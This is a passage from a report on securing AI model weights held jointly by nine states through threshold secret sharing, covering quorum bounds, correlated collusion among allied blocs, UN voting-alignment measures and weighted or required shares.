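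Hostile states can also conceal a valid order. Malkhi and Reiter observe that a compromised computer cannot alter a signed record undetected, but it can suppress an update, such as the revocation of a stolen key, by ignoring it. Similarly, a hostile state could present a genuine authorisation that the members had since cancelled. A key-holder should therefore ask a full quorum for the latest order before contributing its share, and every order should include a date or serial number in its signed text.

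Overlap between quorums prevents conflicting orders because an honest state in both quorums refuses to sign the second one. A larger overlap does not stop a leak, because six colluding states need to decrypt the model only once. The next table compares how many misbehaving states each threshold tolerates, assuming the members use the same m for decrypting the model and signing orders.

| Threshold m | Colluders | Refusals or losses | False shares, unverified | States signing contradictory orders |
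|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

With a five-of-nine threshold, a single dishonest state could get two contradictory orders approved by signing both, because two groups of five may have only that state in common. Five-of-nine still looks attractive for decryption if a leak and a denial are equally harmful, so the members could decrypt with five shares but require six or seven signatures on an order.

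### Listing coalitions instead of counting states

A bound on f treats every group of f states as equally able to turn hostile together, although allies are more likely to do so than rivals. Computers have the same problem. Malkhi and Reiter mention that attackers may be able to capture several machines together if those machines are in one place or run the same software. The cryptographers Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer replaced the number f with a list of the coalitions that might turn hostile. One of them may do so, but nobody knows in advance which.

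Hirt and Maurer studied secure multi-party computation, in which participants calculate something from their private data without revealing the data to each other. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, by Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, gives the two main conditions, which depend on a list of the coalitions that might be bad. If bad participants follow the rules but pool what they learn, any calculation can be done securely exactly when no two coalitions on the list together include everyone. If they may also lie, no three coalitions on the list may together include everyone. When the list consists of every group of f participants out of n, the conditions reduce to 2f < n and 3f < n. *General Adversary Structures in Byzantine Agreement and Multi-Party Computation*, by Brazitikos and Zikas, explains that the three-coalition condition assumes that participants have no digital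 signatures and that no chance of error is allowed.

The custody bound generalises in the same way. A safe rule exists exactly when no coalition that might collude, combined with any coalition that might withhold, includes every member state. If two such coalitions did include every member state, the states that didn't withhold would all belong to the colluding coalition. The rule would have to let them decrypt, to keep the weights available, and also prevent them from decrypting.

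Suppose the nine states consist of five close allies and two pairs, and any one of these three groups might turn hostile, but never two at once. No ordinary threshold works, because it would have to be at least six to stop the five allies from leaking the model and at most four to let the other states decrypt without them. But no two of the groups together include all nine states, so there is a suitable access structure, meaning a rule for which sets of states can decrypt. It allows decryption by the two pairs together, or by all five allies along with either pair.

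Under this rule, the four outsiders can leak the model if the two pairs collude, which the list assumes will not happen. A six-of-nine threshold stops any five states, including combinations nobody thought of, whereas a list guarantees protection only against the coalitions on it. The three groups together also include every state, so the example fails the three-coalition condition, which Malkhi and Reiter require for signed orders when messages may be late. Preventing contradictory orders would take at least four groups.

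States that might collude and states that might withhold their shares need separate lists. Fitzi and colleagues model an attacker who controls some participants but can only read the secrets of others. A state with poor computer security belongs on the collusion list even if its government is loyal, because a foreign intelligence service might copy its share. It doesn't need to be on the withholding list, since it would still contribute its share when asked.

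### Whether governments behave like faults

Unlike faulty computers, governments refuse when refusing serves their interests, and other governments can offer them something to change their minds. A rule that withstands any three states acting as harmfully as possible may therefore reduce availability to guard against behaviour that no government would choose.

The theory can partly accommodate this, because it also covers faults that aren't malicious. Brazitikos and Zikas cite a bound for agreement without signatures in which *a* participants may lie and *b* honest ones may have their messages blocked. It requires 3*a* + 2*b* < *n*, so nine states could tolerate one that lies and two whose communications an attacker has cut. A worst-case bound doesn't predict misbehavior, but holds whatever the motives of up to *f* states, which is useful when an election can change them. This caution is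 easier to justify for leaks than for refusals, because a refusal can be reversed, unlike a leak.

All the bounds above assume that the other n−f states follow the rules, but self-interested states might not. Gordon and Katz (2006), in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, analyse participants who above all want to learn the secret and otherwise want as few others as possible to learn it. Suppose exactly six of the nine states take part and are supposed to publish their shares. A state that stays silent can combine its own share with the other five and recover the key, while the others cannot. Every state has this incentive, so none publishes. If more than six take part, no single state can gain by staying silent while all the others publish, but silence never hurts it and sometimes helps, so the model still stays locked even though no state is hostile.

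Those preferences only partly fit custody. A government may want to keep a military model from its partners, but it has little reason to deny their hospitals a medical one. A state also gains nothing by holding back its decryption share if all the states send their shares privately to a combiner they trust, because a silent state never sees the other five shares. Gordon and Katz propose running an unpredictable number of rounds, some of them dummies, so that a state that holds back risks ending the process before the real round. That is probably unnecessary if the members can agree on a combiner, though agreeing may be difficult.

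A simple count also treats all states as equally hard to corrupt. Garay, Johnson and colleagues instead model an attacker who must spend more resources to corrupt some participants than others. Under a six-of-nine threshold, an attacker who wanted the weights would look for the six shares that were easiest to steal, so it would not matter how well the other three states guarded theirs.

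## How alliances change what a threshold protects against

An attacker who needs several shares has less work if one organisation looks after most of them. In March 2022, attackers robbed Ronin, a blockchain for the online game Axie Infinity. Moving money out required signatures from any five of Ronin's nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. A separate organisation, Axie DAO, ran a fifth and had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the access. Breaking into Sky Mavis therefore gave the attackers all five signatures, and they took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

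Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five to maintain availability, because some validators kept falling behind. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight, which would have stopped these attackers but lets any two validators block a withdrawal.

### Three blocs of three

Allied governments can fail together in much the same way. Suppose the nine states form three blocs of three, and the members of a bloc always act as one. Each bloc has a 10% chance of being willing to collude and a 10% chance of refusing a legitimate request, independently of the other two. Each state is as reliable as before, and the only change is that states in the same bloc no longer act independently.

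Under six-of-nine, a leak now requires at least two blocs to collude. The chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three do is 0.1%, for a total of 2.8%. With independent states, the chance was 0.0064%, so the alliances make a leak about 440 times as likely. Blocking takes four refusals, which also requires at least two blocs, so its chance rises from 0.83% to 2.8%.

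| Threshold m | Blocs needed to leak | Blocs needed to block | Chance of a leak | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 4 to 6 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 7 to 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.1% | 27% |

Raising the threshold from four to six changes nothing here, but raising it to seven lets any one of the three blocs deny everyone access to the weights. If each bloc independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

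Solid blocs also change the answer the cost rule gives. The break-even ratio for moving from six to seven falls from 729 to 9 (24.3% divided by 2.7%), so members who think a leak is 100 times as bad as a denial should choose seven-of-nine and accept losing about one request in four. Few governments would sign such an agreement, so they would do better to reconsider who holds the shares before changing the threshold.

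Thresholds of five and six differ once a share is lost. If one state loses its share under six-of-nine, three refusals are enough to block, so either of the two intact blocs can block on its own. The chance of a block rises from 2.8% to 19%, while under five-of-nine it would stay at 2.8%. However, six-of-nine is safer against collusion. Two colluding blocs need all six of their members, so one government can stop the leak by backing out. Under five-of-nine, the other five could go ahead without it.

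### When allies agree only some of the time

Real allies sometimes disagree. The correlation ρ measures how closely two parties' decisions go together, and is 0 if the decisions are independent and 1 if they always match. Using ρ to calculate the chance of a leak also requires a model of what causes the correlation.

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) uses a common shock: with probability ρ, all members copy a single decision, and otherwise each decides alone. For ρ = 0.3 and the usual 10%, the chance of a leak under six-of-nine is

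0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0.0064% ≈ 3.0%

and the chance of a block is 3.6%. The threshold affects only the second term. Even unanimity would leave a 3% chance of a leak.

The beta-binomial model instead treats 10% as an average. In some periods every state is more tempted to collude, and in others every state is less so. The chance itself varies according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and its average is α/(α+β). *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* gives the correlation between any two members as 1/(α+β+1), so an average of 10% and a correlation of 0.3 require α ≈ 0.233 and β = 2.1. The chance that exactly k of the nine states collude is

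C(9,k) × B(k+α, 9−k+β) ÷ B(α,β)

where B is the beta function. The next table gives the chance of a leak, then of a block, under each model.

| Model | Five-of-nine | Six-of-nine | Seven-of-nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent states | 0.089%, 0.089% | 0.0064%, 0.83% | 0.0003%, 5.3% |
| Common shock, ρ = 0.3 | 3.1%, 3.1% | 3.0%, 3.6% | 3.0%, 6.7% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.3 | 5.6%, 5.6% | 3.4%, 8.9% | 1.8%, 14% |
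| Three solid blocs | 2.8%, 2.8% | 2.8%, 2.8% | 0.1%, 27% |

The chance of a leak under six-of-nine is around 3% in all three correlated models. Requiring a seventh share would not reduce that risk in the common-shock model, but it would roughly halve it in the beta-binomial model and nearly eliminate it in the solid-bloc model.

A convenient summary of lost independence is the effective number of key-holders. The average of n independent decisions, each with variance v, has variance v/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance grows to v(1+(n−1)ρ)/n. The effective number is the count of independent members that would give the same variance:

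n ÷ (1 + (n−1)ρ)

For nine states and ρ = 0.3, the effective number is 9/3.4, or about 2.6. For the three solid blocs it is exactly 3, because 9 of the 36 pairs of states always agree, which makes the average correlation 0.25. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many states join. Adding two members with the same correlation of 0.3 would raise the effective number only from 2.6 to 2.75, so enlarging the group helps much less than it did with independent states.

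The effective number gives poor estimates of the probability of rare events. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) combines it with a bell curve to estimate how often a majority of AI agents is right. The same approximation gives a 0.28% chance of six colluders among nine, less than a tenth of what either model with ρ = 0.3 gives. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), a review of research on correlated voting, warns that groups with identical pairwise correlations can produce very different majority results. The members should therefore ask which states would act together and in what circumstances, because they cannot work this out from a single value of ρ.

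### Why governments decide together

An alliance treaty is the most visible reason to expect governments to act together, but it binds them only loosely. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that states honoured their alliance commitments about 75% of the time. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data and found a rate of 50%, while *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) put it at about two-thirds. If allies break formal promises to fight this often, a bloc whose members always act together over a key is close to a worst case.

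A powerful patron can align states that have no treaty with one another. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) models voters who each copy an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise decide alone. If all voters have the same chance of voting yes, the correlation between two followers is π². If clients copy their patron half the time, the correlation is therefore 0.25 between any two clients and 0.5 between the patron and each client. If one of the nine states had this influence over the other eight, a six-of-nine threshold would have about a 5% chance of a leak and a 9% chance of a block.

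The United States recently applied such pressure at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. In April 2025 it walked out of the agency's talks on charging ships for their emissions and threatened any country that backed the plan. Sixty-three delegations endorsed the plan anyway (Zaritsky and Patrick, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, 2026). The threats came to include sanctions and visa restrictions, and that October governments voted to postpone adoption for a year. They postponed it again on 4 December 2026 (ABC News, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026). The pressure did not have to control every state for the plan to be delayed, and it did not do so.

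Governments that share intelligence are likely to judge a request the same way because they read the same reports, and one forged report could mislead them all. Their agencies also have secure channels and long experience keeping shared secrets, which removes one of the main obstacles to collusion.

A flaw in shared hardware or software could expose or destroy several key shares without any government deciding to do so. Allies are more likely than rivals to share suppliers. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that India, the United States and eight other countries agreed in November 2026 to treat the protection of AI supply chains as a shared endeavour. The agreement may make each country's equipment safer, but it could also add a technical correlation between their key shares to the political one.

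A shared crisis can lead even enemies to make the same choice. During a war or a large cyberattack, most of the nine members might refuse to unlock anything until they understood the threat. This is the situation the common-shock model describes best, and choosing different members would do little to prevent such a shared refusal.

### Colluding together and refusing together

Collusion depends on trust, so it should mostly occur among allies, but states can refuse a request without coordinating. Naharnet's *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships* (2026) attributes the delay to pressure from the United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia, which are hardly a bloc. Conversely, close allies might be willing to leak a model together yet disagree about routine requests.

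The members therefore need separate estimates for collusion and refusal. The next table shows how much worse a leak must be than a denial to justify raising the threshold from six to seven, depending on which decisions follow the three blocs.

| Collusion | Refusal | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 729 |
| By bloc | By bloc | 9 |
| By bloc | Independent | 1.7 |
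| Independent | By bloc | About 4,000 |

If collusion among custodians follows alliance blocs but refusal does not, a seven-of-nine threshold is better for almost anyone who fears a leak of the weights more than a denial of access. Almost nobody should want that threshold if only refusal follows the blocs. Using a single correlation for both behaviors would hide this difference.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, make the same separation for committees that accept or reject proposals. They use one error correlation for good proposals, which correspond here to legitimate requests, and another for bad proposals, which correspond to leaks. They prove that correlation weakens the protection unanimity gives against bad proposals. As the correlation approaches 1, a committee performs like a single member, whatever its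 threshold.

Li and Hai also tested how much correlation matters, using 174,384 votes by 28 language models on problems with known answers. Allowing for correlation changed the best threshold in 41% of cases, but the benefit was modest. Choosing thresholds by the relative harm of the two errors, while assuming independence, cut the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50. Modelling correlation as well cut it to 50.77. Correlation probably matters more in custody, because a leak under six-of-nine is rare and a calculation that assumes independence can understate its chance several hundredfold. Still, a group should probably discuss the relative harm of the two errors before it debates correlations.

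### Spreading the shares across rival blocs

The most direct remedy is to choose key-holders that are unlikely to conspire with each other. If two of the three blocs are such bitter rivals that they would never collude, a leak under six-of-nine needs the third, non-aligned bloc and one of the rivals. The chance of that is 10% × 20%, or 2%, which is only slightly better than the 2.8% without the rivalry. Either rival can still recruit the non-aligned states, so the choice of neutral members matters as much as the rivalry.

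The members could also cap the number of shares any bloc can hold. A bloc with at most m−1 shares cannot leak alone, and one with at most n−m cannot block alone. For six-of-nine these limits are five and three, so the cap is three. If a lower cap leaves four pairs of allies and one unaligned state, the chance of a leak under six-of-nine falls to 0.37%, but the chance of a block rises to 5.2%, since any two pairs can supply four refusals. Five-of-nine would suit that group better, because the chances of a leak and a block would each be 0.86%.

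If one alliance is too large to cap, the agreement could require a second bloc's approval, either in its text or through the way the key is built. For example, if six close allies and three outsiders hold one share each, each group might act together and independently have a 10% chance of trying to leak the model and a 10% chance of refusing to release it. Under a plain six-of-nine rule, the allies can leak or block the model alone, so the chance of each is 10%. If at least one share has to come from an outsider, a leak takes both groups and its chance falls to 1%. But either group can now block a release, so the chance of a block rises to 19%.

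A threshold that protects against a rival thus also gives that rival a veto. The Soviet Union openly sought such a veto in 1961, when it proposed that a "troika" of one Communist, one Westerner and one neutral handle major world problems. Time's *Russia* noted that the three had to be unanimous. Moscow also wanted a troika to head the UN Secretariat but had dropped that demand by October, according to *Soviet 'Troika' Plan Dropped*.

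A commission with much the same balance had been supervising the ceasefire in Vietnam since 1954, with members from Canada, Communist Poland and neutral India. Its inspection teams could act only unanimously. The Government of Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control* reports that they rarely agreed immediately, and could inspect a ship or site only after a potentially embarrassing incident was over. Both Vietnamese governments also obstructed inspections by keeping the teams away from ports and airfields. The commission could act when it did not need all three members, as in June 1962, when it published a special report over Polish dissent, according to the State Department's *208. Editorial Note*.

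Requiring agreement from two of three blocs denies each bloc a veto, but it depends on a third bloc, which may become hard to find in AI politics. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft American letter telling 35 partner countries that they cannot also join China's rival AI framework. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's grouping had grown from 29 members to 38. If nine key-holders split into solid blocs of five and four, a six-of-nine threshold would give each side a veto, while five-of-nine would let the larger side unlock or withhold the model on its own.

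## Estimating alignment from votes at the United Nations

A cap on each bloc's shares works only if the members know which states are in each bloc. The longest public record of governments' positions is their votes in the UN General Assembly, where each member state can vote yes, vote no or abstain.

### The roll-call record

*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses the UN library's dataset of recorded votes in regular sessions from 1946 to 2025. The dataset contains 841,403 votes by individual countries on 5,555 non-unanimous adopted resolutions. Absences count as missing data, not as abstentions.

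Most resolutions pass without a recorded vote. According to the US State Department, about 72% passed by acclamation in 2024. One version of the department's "voting coincidence" score counts each of these as agreement between every country and the United States, as the Jewish Virtual Library explains. A country that sided with the United States on only half of the contested votes would then score 86%.

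Recorded votes can be lopsided too. In March 2026 the Assembly passed a resolution on International Coffee Day by 150 votes to 1, with one abstention, according to a list from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2026). Over the whole period, Mexico supported 92.6% of the resolutions in Chupilkin's data, Indonesia 91.4%, Brazil 87.5%, China 84.8% and India 82.6%. If two states each voted yes 90% of the time and no otherwise, and decided independently, they would agree on 82% of votes (0.9² + 0.1²) even though the correlation between their votes would be zero.

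### Agreement beyond chance

The standard measure of agreement is the S score, which Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter proposed in 1999. Score a yes as 1, an abstention as 0 and a no as −1. If two states cast votes x and y on N resolutions,

S = 1 − 2 × Σ(x − y)² ÷ 4N

The largest possible squared difference is 4, so S runs from −1 for constant opposition to 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose three states vote on ten resolutions.

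| State | Resolutions 1 to 8 | Resolution 9 | Resolution 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | Abstain | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | No |

A and C take opposite sides on both contested resolutions. Their squared differences add up to 8, so S is 1 − 16/40, or 0.6, which looks like a fairly close friendship.

Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance?*, traced this problem to the benchmark. S always assumes that chance alone would produce half of the maximum disagreement, however the two states usually vote. Häge instead divides the observed disagreement by the amount to expect from the states' own voting habits. One such measure is Scott's π:

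π = 1 − Σ(x − y)² ÷ [Σ(x − g)² + Σ(y − g)²]

Here g is the average of all the votes the two states cast, which is 0.8 for A and C. Each state has nine votes that are 0.2 above the average and one that is 1.8 below it, so each sum in the denominator is 9 × 0.04 + 3.24 = 3.6. The result is 1 − 8/7.2, or −0.11.

| Pair | Same vote | S | π |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| A and C | 80% | 0.60 | −0.11 |
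| B and C | 80% | 0.75 | −0.10 |

Häge also considers Cohen's κ, which additionally adjusts for differences in how often states form ties. That makes sense for alliances, because Luxembourg lacks the resources to form as many as the United States can. But voting no takes no more resources than voting yes, so a state that casts more no votes probably does disagree more. Häge therefore considers π the better choice for UN votes.

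The correction can change the ranking as well as the scores. When Häge calculated S from alliance treaties, Britain appeared closer to China than to the United States throughout the Cold War, mainly because neither Britain nor China had alliances with most other countries. Under π and κ, Britain's score with China was negative for most of the period.

### Ideal points

Agreement scores have another weakness, which is that they cannot show which of two states has moved. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, instead gave each state a position, or ideal point, on a line that reflects its attitude to the US-led liberal order. In the version that Chupilkin uses, a state's inclination to support a resolution is

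z = βθ + ε

where θ is the state's position in that session, β measures how sharply the resolution separates states along the line, and ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. Each resolution also has two cutpoints that turn z into a vote. Take a resolution with β = −1 and cutpoints at −1 and 0, so that a state votes no if z is below −1, abstains if it is between −1 and 0, and votes yes if it is higher.

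| Position θ | No | Abstain | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| 0 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| −1 | 2% | 14% | 84% |

A state at −1 is about 37 times as likely to vote yes on this resolution as a state at 2, so a yes vote is strong evidence of a state's position. If β were zero, as it might be for a resolution on coffee, all three states would be equally likely to vote yes, and the vote would provide no information about their positions.

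The model also ties each state's position to its position in the previous session, and it uses resolutions that return year after year to keep the scale steady. Judging by these repeated resolutions, most of the shift in voting alignment in 2025 came from the United States. The polling firm Focaldata had found countries voting less with the United States and more with China, which Semafor's *Global powers pivot toward China, report shows* (2026) reported as a shift toward Beijing. Erik Voeten replied in Good Authority's *The world isn't moving away from the U.S* (2026) that the United States had changed its vote on 12 repeated resolutions, its highest number in any year, while 104 countries, including its main allies, had changed none.

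The measures can diverge widely, as they do in Chupilkin's work on the politics of AI models. GPT-5, asked for its position on every resolution, supported 97.3% of them. The permanent Security Council member closest to it this century is Russia by ideal points but China by S. China also votes yes most of the time.

### From scores to correlations and blocs

Of the three measures, π is the closest to what a threshold calculation needs. When two states' votes have the same average and spread, π equals the ordinary correlation coefficient. Nine candidate key-holders form 36 pairs, and the average π over those pairs can serve as a first estimate of ρ. For states A, B and C the average is 0.19, so together they count as about 2.2 independent states. Using S as the correlation instead would give 0.77 and lower the count to only 1.2.

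One year of votes gives only a rough estimate of alignment. The Assembly holds about 90 roll-call votes a year, according to IGCC's *Two Ways Trump May Attack the UN*, so even if the votes were independent, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.1. The actual error is larger because many votes concern the same issues. Israel-related resolutions alone made up about 16% of those adopted by vote in 2024. Pooling ten years of votes would reduce the error, but it requires assuming that alignments don't change over that period.

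Ideal points are harder to convert, because the distance between two states is not a correlation. Two states at 0 have no distance between them, but the model treats their votes as independent after accounting for each resolution's popularity. Researchers more often use positions to sort states into blocs, with partly arbitrary boundaries. Focaldata works from vote correlations and places countries on a scale from −1 (the United States) to 1 (China). It counts those between −0.3 and 0.3 as neutral, so a country at 0.29 is neutral while one at 0.31 is aligned with China. *Understanding Geopolitical Alignments Through Covariate Augmented Spectral Clustering* (2026) groups countries by both their votes and their GDP per capita. This may be more useful to economists than to custodians, because similar incomes don't indicate a willingness to conspire. Members would do better to try several groupings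 and look for a threshold that is tolerable under all of them.

Recent voting positions offer little support for treating the West as one bloc. Chupilkin's published averages and distances for 2001 to 2025 imply mean positions, in standard deviations, of about 2.24 for the United States, no more than 1.19 for France and about 0.07 for Russia. France has therefore averaged at least one standard deviation from its American ally. The gap has probably grown, because the United States voted against 90% of the resolutions that passed by vote in 2025, according to a Japanese newspaper's count reported in News Arena India's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026). Voeten found Israel and Argentina closest to the new American position.

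The published π values in *Chance-Corrected Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity (FPSIM Version 2) Data* stop in 2015, so members would have to calculate pairwise scores themselves from the UN's file.

### The Ukraine votes

On 24 February 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine and European countries proposed a resolution calling for Russia to withdraw. It passed by 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions (United Nations, *At 3-Year Mark of Russian Federation's Invasion*). China abstained, while the United States voted against it alongside Russia, Belarus, Israel and Hungary, which is a member of both NATO and the EU (Yemets and Protz, 2025, *UN adopts Ukraine's resolution condemning Russia, US votes against*).

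The United States submitted a rival text that called for an end to the war without mentioning the invasion. The Assembly adopted amendments, proposed by France on behalf of European states, that added a reference to the invasion. The amended text passed 93 to 8 with 73 abstentions, including one from the United States.

A year later the Assembly voted for an immediate ceasefire by 107 to 12, with 51 abstentions. The United States and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Marks 'Grim' Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine*. Euromaidan Press's *UNGA backs Ukraine's peace resolution with 107 votes* (2026) reports that the United States had first tried and failed to remove the wording on territorial integrity.

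The next table gives the S score for each vote on its own, comparing the United States with Russia and with a European state that supported all three texts.

| Vote on Ukraine | For and against | US vote | S with European supporter | S with Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 141 to 7 | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| February 2025 | 93 to 18 | No | −1 | 1 |
| February 2026 | 107 to 12 | Abstain | 0.5 | 0.5 |

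On this one issue, the United States and its European allies went from complete agreement to complete opposition in two years, with a change of US president in between. A custody agreement signed in 2023 might well have counted them as one bloc when capping how many key shares each bloc could hold. Capital Economics' *The Shape of the Fractured World in 2026* reports that voting alignment between the United States and its allies fell from a record high under Biden to a record low in 2025, but it finds no sign that the core alliances are breaking apart. The old bloc would therefore be obsolete only if votes predict what a government does with a key share better than alliances do.

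### Cheap votes and costly decisions

Assembly resolutions are mostly non-binding, and a vote has few consequences for a government beyond how other governments react. By contrast, withholding a key share could cut off a partner's hospitals from the model. Governments would also collude in secret, whereas roll-call votes are public.

A country's vote can reflect its interests and fears as well as its beliefs. Clingendael's *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026) lists food security, trade with Russia and strategic voting among the reasons countries avoid condemning Moscow. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Power politics and the fear factor* argues that fear of American reprisals changed votes in February 2025, especially in Latin America, which had overwhelmingly backed earlier resolutions against Russia. A vote cast out of fear is poor evidence of what a government believes, but it may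 be decent evidence of how that government would respond to a request for its key share if the country it fears objected.

Alignment measured from governments' actions is only weakly correlated with alignment measured from votes. In *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth*, Fan (2025) used a language model to compile 373,020 events between countries, such as agreements, sanctions and military attacks, and scored each from −10 for extreme conflict to 10 for extreme cooperation. A pair's alignment in a given year is a weighted average of its events, with each event losing 30% of its weight per year. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) compares event-based scores of this kind with distances between ideal points, and finds an average correlation of only 0.06 after the 1960s. After 2007, countries' votes continued to become more similar while relations between them worsened.

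*Conceptualizing and Measuring Geopolitical Alignments* (2026) distinguishes alignment as agreement, which votes capture, from alignment as a relationship, which shows up in alliances or arms transfers. Saudi Arabia looks aligned with China by its views on world order and with the United States by its security ties, and this difference doesn't make either measure wrong. A custody group that includes Saudi Arabia would need to consider both. Voting records are more relevant to refusals, because a government can decide alone how to vote and whether to refuse. Relationships are a better guide to collusion, which depends on trust.

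Each kind of evidence about relationships between states has faults. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) objects that states sign alliances for any number of reasons and calls alliance measures somewhat anachronistic. Greece and Turkey are both in NATO, yet Fan's scores show their relations deteriorating sharply after Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974. Joining another country's sanctions means giving up trade, so it is better evidence than a vote that a government will accept losses alongside its partners. But Fan notes that sanctions and alliances show only changes in a relationship's status, not in its intensity. Arms transfers show dependence. A government that relies on one supplier for ammunition and spare parts has given that supplier some leverage over its key share, regardless of how friendly the two countries are.

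Members could also use only votes on the subjects most relevant to custody. *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (Bailey and Voeten, 2018) found that a single dimension usually suffices, but estimates from one issue, such as arms control, may suit some questions better.

### Ranking groups of key-holders

These estimates are good enough to compare possible memberships. A set of nine states with an average π of 0.1 is worth 5 independent states, while a set of nine with an average of 0.3 is worth about 2.6. If event scores and arms ties also show less alignment in the first set, the members have a sound reason to prefer it.

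They should not go on to quote a probability of a leak. The next table shows results for both sets under a six-of-nine rule, using the beta-binomial model from the discussion of alliances and two guesses at the average chance that a state would collude.

| Average chance that a state would collude | Leak, ρ = 0.1 | Leak, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54% | 3.4% |
| 1% | 0.016% | 0.25% |

The first set is safer under either guess, but the risk differs more than tenfold between the rows. No number of UN votes can show which row is right, because votes measure how closely governments' positions align, not how often a government would secretly break a treaty.

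## Giving some states more shares or a required share

Under a six-of-nine rule, New Zealand's share would count for as much as that of the United States. A large state may refuse to join on those terms, and smaller ones may want a guarantee that no single alliance can decrypt the weights. The members can instead agree on a list of coalitions that may decrypt them. Any list is possible as long as adding a state to a listed coalition never stops it from decrypting. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to turn any such list, called an access structure, into key shares.

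### Several shares for one state

The simplest method is to give an important state more than one share in Shamir's scheme. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) described a company whose president has three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. With a threshold of three, the president can sign a cheque alone, a vice-president needs one colleague, and any three executives can sign together.

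The same method works on the 3-of-5 curve from the start of this report, whose points were 11, 2, 3, 14 and 1. State A could hold the first two points, and B, C and D one each. Any three points are still enough to recover the key, 13. State A then needs only one partner, while B, C and D can recover the key without A only if all three take part.

Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, objected that giving privileged members more shares leaves them with the most secret data to protect. The amount of data hardly matters to a government, since even 52 shares take up only 1,664 bytes, but concentrating them is a risk because a thief who breaks into that government's vault gets all 52 at once. Ronin lost its money in much the same way, when one company controlled five of nine signatures.

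States would also want proof that the dealer gave them consistent shares. *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing* (Shehata, Han and Thyagarajan, 2025) provides this for a different kind of weighting, in which each party has its own prime number and the prime's length in bits is the party's weight. A party's share is the remainder when the dealer divides one large secret number by that party's prime. A party with a weight of 40 therefore stores one 40-bit remainder instead of 40 shares. Enough remainders together determine the large number, and with it the key.

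For a large network such as the blockchain Ethereum, with 365 parties of very unequal weight, Shehata and colleagues calculate that the dealer would broadcast 12,640 bytes instead of 219,200 with separate shares. But generating the proof took over five minutes for just four parties. They call this too slow for practical use, though their software was not optimised.

Their scheme also has two thresholds. Groups above the upper one can recover the key and groups below the lower one learn nothing, but the scheme guarantees neither for groups in between. At the usual 128-bit security level, the gap must exceed 256 units of weight, and the largest weight their proofs allow on a common 256-bit curve is 127. With nine states, the gap would exceed any two states' combined weight, so the scheme could not guarantee both that six states can recover the key and that five learn nothing. Splitting each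 state into several virtual parties would fix this but lose the saving.

Nine states don't need the saving in data, because the older method that Shehata and colleagues use as their baseline would take only about 5 kilobytes of broadcast data and 3 kilobytes of private data for 100 ordinary shares with a threshold of 67.

### Required shares and quotas for blocs

Some rules cannot be expressed by giving some participants extra shares. *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (Benaloh and Leichter, 1990) gives an example with four participants, in which A and B may recover the secret together, and so may C and D, but no other pair may. The larger holder in each permitted pair would need at least half the threshold number of shares, so those two holders could also recover the secret together, which the rule forbids.

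The rule suggested earlier for five allies and two pairs has the same problem. It lets the five allies decrypt with either complete pair, but not with one member of each. Suppose there are two groups, each made up of the allies and one pair, and both have enough shares. If the pairs swap one member, the combined total of the two groups stays the same, so at least one group still has enough shares to decrypt, even though the rule forbids both.

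Benaloh and Leichter's solution is to write the rule using "and", "or" and thresholds, and then to divide the key one step at a time:

- For "and", the dealer splits the key into random numbers that add up to it, and gives one to each side.
- For "or", the dealer gives the same number to both sides.
- For a threshold, the dealer uses Shamir's scheme.

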